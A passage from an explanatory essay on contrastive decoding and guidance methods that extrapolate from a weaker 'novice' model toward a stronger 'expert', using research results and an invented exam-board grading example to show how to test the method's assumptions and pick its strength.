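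This is evidence for error correction, but the study compared directions by the features of a recognition network instead of by squared error. Also, a model that followed its ideal direction perfectly would reproduce the training images. The two findings can therefore both be correct. Neither shows how much of the improvement in finished pictures comes from correcting accumulated mistakes.

Some of the difference between two models has little to do with the content of the picture. In *Representation Conditioning for Generation*, Razavi, Leng and Zheng (2026) separated the difference in their autoguidance pair into a part that only rescales the expert's prediction and a part that changes its direction. The rescaling part accounted for 50–60% of the length of the difference, and it made colors oversaturated as w grew. When they removed it, they could raise w to between 2.5 and 3 before colors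 became oversaturated, compared with about 2 before.

Better output at a higher strength therefore doesn't prove that the predictions have moved toward the truth. People who use image generators want convincing and varied pictures, so they don't need that proof. An exam board does need it, because the overall spread of marks can be realistic even when individual students' marks have become less accurate.

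### Making a novice from the model's own output

*Neon* (Alemohammad, Wang and Baraniuk, 2025) makes the novice by briefly training a copy of the model on images the model generated, which normally makes a generator worse. It then extrapolates the model's weights as *EpiCoDe* does, with the original model as the expert.

The method needs no new real images, and it doesn't need a second model when generating pictures. It improved the FID of xAR-L, an image generator that was already among the best, from 1.28 to 1.02 with 0.36% more training computation. It also improved a face-generating diffusion model's FID from 2.39 to 1.12.

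As with other kinds of guidance, a lower FID didn't mean that each picture was more realistic. In a diffusion model trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, precision (the share of generated images that resemble real ones) fell steadily as λ rose, while recall (how much of the variety in real images the model covers) rose and then fell. Classifier-free guidance, by contrast, tends to raise precision and lower recall. Tuning the two methods together lowered the FID of one generator, VAR-d16, from 3.30 to 2.01.

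*Neon* uses gradients to state when its method works. A gradient lists how the training loss would change if each weight increased slightly, and training moves the weights against it. For a small enough step, the method works if the gradient on real images and the gradient on the model's own images point in broadly opposite directions, meaning that their inner product is negative after allowing for how the training method scales each weight.

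For example, a model with two weights might have a loss gradient of (1, −2) on real images and (−1, 1) on its own images. The inner product is −1 − 2 = −3. A training step of size 0.1 on the model's own images changes the weights by (0.1, −0.1), which raises the loss on real images by about 0.3. Moving the same distance in the opposite direction from the original weights (λ = 1) lowers that loss by about 0.3. A much larger λ can still raise the loss, because the gradient changes as the weights move.

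Alemohammad and colleagues prove that the gradients oppose each other when a model is already close to the best it could be and its sampling method favors the most probable images. Most generators sample this way, so their output contains too many typical images and too few unusual ones. Training on that output makes the imbalance worse, and the reverse step shifts probability back toward the unusual images. In practice, weaker models also benefited. A model trained on 30,000 real images and improved with *Neon* performed nearly as well as one trained on 50,000 without it.

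The theory predicts that if a generator favored improbable images instead, the two gradients would point in broadly the same direction. Training the model on its own output would then improve it, and *Neon* would make it worse.

The source of the novice's training images matters too. The method lowered one diffusion model's FID from 1.97 to 1.38 when the novice was trained on that model's own images, but only to 1.59 and 1.80 with images from two other kinds of generator. When Alemohammad and colleagues trained the novice on artificially corrupted photographs instead, moving away from it brought no improvement.

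## How to test the assumptions before relying on the contrast

Anyone with past questions and known answers can test most of the assumptions behind a contrast before using it. The procedure starts with choosing the two sources and ends with choosing the strength of the contrast. At several points, the right decision may be to stop and keep the expert's predictions unchanged.

In this invented example, an exam board has 400 essays whose correct marks a panel settled after long discussion. Students wrote 300 of them on set questions and 100 on topics of their own choice. For each essay, the board's model predicts the marks that a senior grader and a junior grader would each give. The model's training data excluded these essays, because including them would make its predictions look more accurate than they will be on new essays.

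### Choose sources that differ in skill and little else

A contrast exaggerates every difference between its sources, so the board should compare seniors and juniors who marked the same kinds of essay under the same instructions. The equivalent for AI models is a pair from one family that share the same training text and task and differ only in size or length of training. Such a pair tends to share mistakes, and most differences in style cancel. The pair still needs testing, because the experiments with text diffusion models showed that a copy saved earlier in the same training run can have different faults.

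When no suitable novice is available, people sometimes make one. *Alleviating Hallucinations of Large Language Models through Induced Hallucinations* (Zhang, Cui and colleagues, 2025) introduced Induce-then-Contrast Decoding, which trains a copy of a language model on false statements so that it produces falsehoods more often but keeps its general abilities, then subtracts the copy's predictions from the original model's. The table gives the share of TruthfulQA questions on which Llama 2 chat models gave the best answer the highest score.

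| Expert | Novice | Expert alone | With contrast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | 7B trained on false answers | 37.6 | 46.3 |
| 7B | 1.3B trained on false answers | 37.6 | 43.0 |
| 7B | 7B before its chat training | 37.6 | 41.8 |
| 7B | the same 7B, told to make things up | 37.6 | 37.9 |
| 13B | ordinary 7B | 37.8 | 28.2 |
| 70B | ordinary 7B | 37.7 | 33.7 |

The last two rows show the risk of choosing an expert by its size. The three chat models score almost the same on this test when used alone, so subtracting the small one amplified differences that had little to do with accuracy here.

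The method also helped when the model wrote biographies, but by less. The share of correct facts rose from 63.8% to 66.3% with a novice trained on 3,500 false biographies from ChatGPT.

Such induced faults may not closely resemble natural ones. When Zhang and colleagues trained the novice on 294 false answers that the expert itself had given, the method scored 39.2, about the same as with 1,000 artificial falsehoods (39.1) but well below the score with 10,000 (46.3). Real mistakes therefore seem more useful per example, though nobody tested 10,000 of them. *HICD* (2025), which induces false statements by disturbing a model's attention, found that some of the induced errors made the contrast harmful on factual tasks. *DHI* (2026) trains its novice on factual data with an altered objective, so it doesn't need made-up falsehoods, but it is still necessary to check that the novice's errors match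 the expert's.

The TruthfulQA test is another reason for caution. *Gaming TruthfulQA* (TurnTrout, 2025) reports that a simple decision tree could score 79.6% on the multiple-choice version without seeing the questions. TurnTrout also advises against using HaluEval, the source of the novice's 10,000 false answers. Zhang and colleagues found no overlapping text between the two data sets. But if the false answers in both are worded similarly, a novice could help the expert avoid that wording without making it better informed. The biographies don't have this problem, which is one reason to give their smaller gain more weight.

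### Regress the novice's error on the expert's

For each essay, the board subtracts the correct mark from both predictions and fits a line through the origin:

slope = sum of (novice's error × expert's error) ÷ sum of (expert's error)²

This regression estimates the error slope, ρk, which must exceed 1 for a small step to reduce squared error. Most statistics programs add an intercept by default, but that would be a mistake here because an intercept absorbs each source's average error, including any general leniency that the contrast might correct.

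If the essays are independent and the scatter around the line is even, the standard error of the slope is about s/√n, where n is the number of essays and s is the typical size of the remainder divided by the typical size of the expert's error. In the invented data, the slope is 1.5, the remainder is typically 1.6 marks and the seniors' error is typically 2 marks, so s is 0.8. With 400 essays, the standard error is 0.8/√400 = 0.04, and the 95% interval runs from 1.42 to 1.58. With only 25 essays, the interval would run from 1.18 to 1.82.

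| Essays | Number | Slope | 95% interval | Squared error at λ = 0.5 (seniors = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Set questions | 300 | 1.7 | 1.62 to 1.78 | 0.55 |
| Own topics | 100 | 0.9 | 0.76 to 1.04 | 1.23 |
| All | 400 | 1.5 | 1.42 to 1.58 | 0.72 |

Juniors are less accurate than seniors on both kinds of essay, but only on set questions do they make the same mistakes as seniors to a greater degree. A board that looked only at the last row would cut its total squared error by 28% but make the marks less accurate for one in four students.

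When the interval includes 1, the sensible default is not to extrapolate. Using more essays or averaging several juniors' marks on each essay would narrow the interval, but may not be worth the effort. Even if the true slope for students' own topics were 1.04, the top of its interval, the best λ would remove only 0.3% of the squared error.

A slope of 1 can mean that the novice has no information that the expert lacks. Satopää and Ungar (2015), in *Combining and Extremizing Real-Valued Forecasts*, think it very unlikely that one forecaster knows everything a whole group knows. It is more plausible that one of two models trained on the same text knows everything the other knows.

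If mistakes in the "correct" marks are unrelated to the graders' mistakes, they also pull the slope toward 1. The board may therefore miss a useful contrast, but it is unlikely to find one that isn't there.

### Count the answers that the contrast corrects and breaks

For pass-or-fail verdicts, the board counts how many wrong answers become right and how many right answers become wrong. In the next table, "15 / 5" means 15 corrected and 5 broken. A verdict is "clear" if the model gives it a probability of at least 70% under the "senior" tag.

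| Essays | Number | λ = 0.25 | λ = 0.5 | λ = 1 | λ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Set questions, clear | 200 | 0 / 0 | 1 / 0 | 3 / 1 | 5 / 6 |
| Set questions, close | 100 | 9 / 2 | 15 / 5 | 22 / 10 | 26 / 16 |
| Own topics, clear | 60 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 1 | 1 / 3 | 1 / 7 |
| Own topics, close | 40 | 1 / 2 | 2 / 4 | 3 / 7 | 4 / 10 |
| All | 400 | 10 / 4 | 18 / 10 | 29 / 21 | 36 / 39 |

At λ = 0.5 the contrast changes only 28 of the 400 verdicts, so the evidence is weaker than the number of essays suggests. If each change were equally likely to help or to hurt, there would be about a 9% chance that at least 18 of the 28 would help. For set questions alone, the chance of a split of 16 to 5 or better would be 1.3%. The board can take that figure seriously because it already had a reason, from the slopes, to separate the two kinds of essay. If it had found the pattern by searching dozens of subgroups,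 it would need new essays to confirm the pattern.

Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *CONCOR*, made the same kind of count for LLaVA-1.5, a 7-billion-parameter model that answers questions about images. The model had to pick which of five objects appeared in each of 2,000 photographs, and it was right 71.1% of the time on its own. The novice was always the same model, handicapped in some way.

| The novice's handicap | Corrected | Broken | Accuracy at λ = 1 | At λ = 3 |
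|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise in the image | 62 | 100 | 69.2% | 63.3% |
| A misleading instruction | 135 | 8 | 77.5% | 83.2% |
| Only the least informative parts of the image (SID) | 288 | 81 | 81.5% | 77.2% |
| Image features altered according to attention (AvisC) | 255 | 15 | 83.1% | 87.2% |

The number of answers a method breaks is a better guide to the effect of a stronger contrast than the number it corrects. SID looked better than the misleading instruction at λ = 1 because it corrected twice as many answers, but it broke 81, and its accuracy fell when Chen and colleagues raised λ to 3. The two methods that broke few answers gained accuracy.

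Success with one model is also weak evidence of success with another. The misleading instruction lowered the accuracy of InstructBLIP, a different model with 13 billion parameters, from 21.8% to 12.8%.

A gain in accuracy doesn't prove that the novice supplied useful information, so the board should also try replacing the contrast with something uninformative. *Rethinking the Effectiveness of Contrastive Decoding in Mitigating Hallucinations in MLLMs* did this for questions about whether an object is in a picture. Adding the same constant to the log-odds of "yes" on every question gave 86.9% accuracy, compared with 85.5% for greedy decoding, and beat all three contrasts tested. When the same model described pictures, 57.2% of descriptions contained invented objects with the noisy-image contrast, compared with 51.4% when random numbers of about the same size replaced it. An earlier paper,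 *The Mirage of Performance Gains* (2025), matched the contrast's gains on yes-or-no questions without a novice, by making models answer "yes" more often.

These results and *CONCOR* involve different kinds of question, which may explain why they seem to contradict each other. A general push toward "yes" can raise the score on yes-or-no questions, but it cancels out when a model chooses among five objects. For the exam board, the equivalent control is to make every verdict slightly stricter or more lenient. If that also gains 8 verdicts, the board doesn't need the juniors.

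### Add a source of middling skill

Testing whether predictions change linearly with skill takes a third source. Suppose the board's model can also predict marks for graders with two years' experience. For any group of essays, the board can calculate how far these graders have moved from the juniors toward the seniors:

share = (middling − novice) ÷ (expert − novice)

| Essays | Junior | Middling | Senior | Share |
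|---|---|---|---|---|
| Set questions, long | 14.0 | 13.2 | 12.4 | 0.5 |
| Set questions, short | 8.0 | 8.8 | 9.6 | 0.5 |
| Own topics | 11.6 | 12.4 | 12.0 | 2.0 |

The share should stay the same across different kinds of essay, but it doesn't have to be 0.5. If it were 0.8 everywhere, the middling graders would be closer to the seniors in skill. The share does hold steady on set questions, but on students' own topics the middling graders have gone past the seniors, so the direction of the contrast depends on which group the board uses as the novice.

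When the shares vary, another scale may fit better. Suppose novice, middling and expert estimates are $400, $283 and $200 for one repair, and $900, $300 and $100 for another. The shares are 0.59 and 0.75 in dollars, but both are 0.5 on a logarithmic scale, so the logarithmic scale is better for extrapolation.

This check uses only predictions, so the board can run it on thousands of new essays whose correct marks nobody knows. For the same reason, it can't show whether the line points toward those marks.

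### Hide the best source

A more demanding test leaves out the seniors. The board treats the middling graders as the expert, keeps the juniors as the novice, and compares the extrapolated marks with the correct ones. Because the middling graders are halfway between the juniors and the seniors on set questions, λ = 1 should bring the extrapolated marks to about the seniors' level. The entries below are average squared errors.

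| Essays | Middling graders (λ = 0) | λ = 0.5 | λ = 1 | λ = 2 | Hidden seniors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Set questions | 8.1 | 6.3 | 5.1 | 4.7 | 4.0 |
| Own topics | 4.8 | 6.7 | 10.1 | 21.3 | 4.0 |

On set questions, the contrast closes most of the gap between the middling graders and the seniors. It doesn't reach the seniors' accuracy because extrapolation also magnifies the random differences between the two lower groups. The error is lower still at λ = 2, which is beyond the seniors' level if the scale is straight. This is mildly encouraging because the direction learned from weaker graders still led toward the correct marks past that level. On students' own topics, every step increases the error, as the slope of 0.9 suggested.

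The board has to compare the contrast's results with the correct marks, not just with the seniors' marks, because a contrast that matched the seniors perfectly would also reproduce their mistakes.

With the Pythia language models described earlier, for example, the contrast covered only about a quarter of the distance from the expert to the next larger model on science questions, even at the best strength.

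### Choose a small strength on held-out data

The board should choose λ on essays that played no part in the earlier steps. Suppose it has another 200 essays on set questions, and finds these average squared errors:

| λ | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squared error | 4.1 | 3.0 | 2.5 | 2.4 | 2.9 |

The error is lowest at λ = 0.75, but 0.5 is the better choice. The difference in error is only 0.1, which could easily be chance, and stopping short gives up little of the possible gain. Because the squared error is quadratic in λ, going a fraction f of the way to the best λ brings 2f − f² of the possible gain. Half the best step therefore brings 75% of that gain, while three times the best step raises the error by three times the possible gain.

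*Solving the Forecast Combination Puzzle* (2023) explains why the data rarely show which of two such close choices is better. When two combinations weight the same forecasts differently, variation in the forecasts themselves can hide the effect of the weights, so detecting a difference takes much larger samples than forecasters usually have.

Forecasters have learned not to trust the formula's λ. Estimating the weights adds variance, as described earlier, and Claeskens and colleagues show that it can also add bias. If the forecasts and weights come from the same data, the combination can be biased even when every forecast in it is unbiased. The "optimal" combination is then not guaranteed to beat a simple average, or even a single forecast.

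Radchenko and colleagues combined forecasts from the European Central Bank's survey with no limits on the weights. The estimates for two-year growth forecasts ranged from about −30 to +25, and the combined forecasts did worse than a simple average on five of six tasks, with up to nine times its squared error. They then put a lower limit on the weights and chose that limit by testing on later data. Two of their five methods beat the simple average on all six tasks, while the other three still did worse on inflation.

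A limit on how negative the weight can be doesn't need to be exact. In one simulation, which estimated weights from 30 observations, the best weight on the worse forecast was −0.29. Estimating the weight but never letting it fall below −0.26 gave a squared error only 1.4% above the lowest possible.

λ = 0 should always stay among the options. Kim and colleagues, who studied corrections to electricity forecasts, found that single correction methods raised squared error by up to 102% where the published forecast was already very accurate. Their own method keeps the uncorrected forecast as one of three candidates and shifts weight toward whichever has recently done best. Across 28 benchmark tests, it never raised the error by more than 0.15% and lowered it by up to 11.5%. In the invented example, the board would use λ = 0.5 for set questions and 0 for students' own topics.

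### What the tests cannot show

None of these steps can reveal an error that every source shares with the "correct" answers. If the panel and all the graders overrate confident prose, the seniors' marks will look accurate, the slope will reflect only the graders' other mistakes, and the extrapolated marks will keep the bias. Shared errors can be large. In the European Central Bank's survey of about 100 forecasters, growth one year ahead fell outside the range of all the forecasts in 83% of periods. Those errors became visible once growth was measured, but an essay has no later outcome to check its marks against. Adding panel members with different training would help, because they are less likely to share the same biases.

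The tests also can't show that the pattern continues above the best available source. Hiding the seniors tests the step from middling to senior graders, and the next step may be different. Perhaps graders lose their taste for long essays as they gain experience, and a still better grader differs from a senior in knowing the subject better. The contrast between juniors and seniors would then keep correcting for length when that was no longer the problem.

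Questions whose answers become checkable later can provide partial evidence. A disputed mathematical answer may get a proof, a forecast can be compared with the outcome, and an essay may be re-marked on appeal by examiners who don't know the first mark. The most informative cases are those the expert originally got wrong. For a fair test, the board has to fix λ and record its extrapolated predictions before the answers arrive, and it has to wait for the final answers. Kim and colleagues' method improved the forecasts for only four of seven European electricity zones when it learned from provisional figures, but for all seven with the final figures. Questions that become checkable may also be easier than those that never do, so success on them is weaker evidence about the rest.

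The board can notice some warning signs even without correct answers. An extrapolated mark above the maximum means the step is too long or the scale is wrong. If two reasonable choices of novice move the same essay's mark in opposite directions, the contrast reflects something other than skill. If nearly all the changed verdicts go from fail to pass, the board may only have lowered its standard. If the gap between senior and junior predictions is much wider on this year's essays than on the 400 in the test, the measured slope may no longer apply. In that case, the board should go back to λ = 0 until it has marked a new sample.
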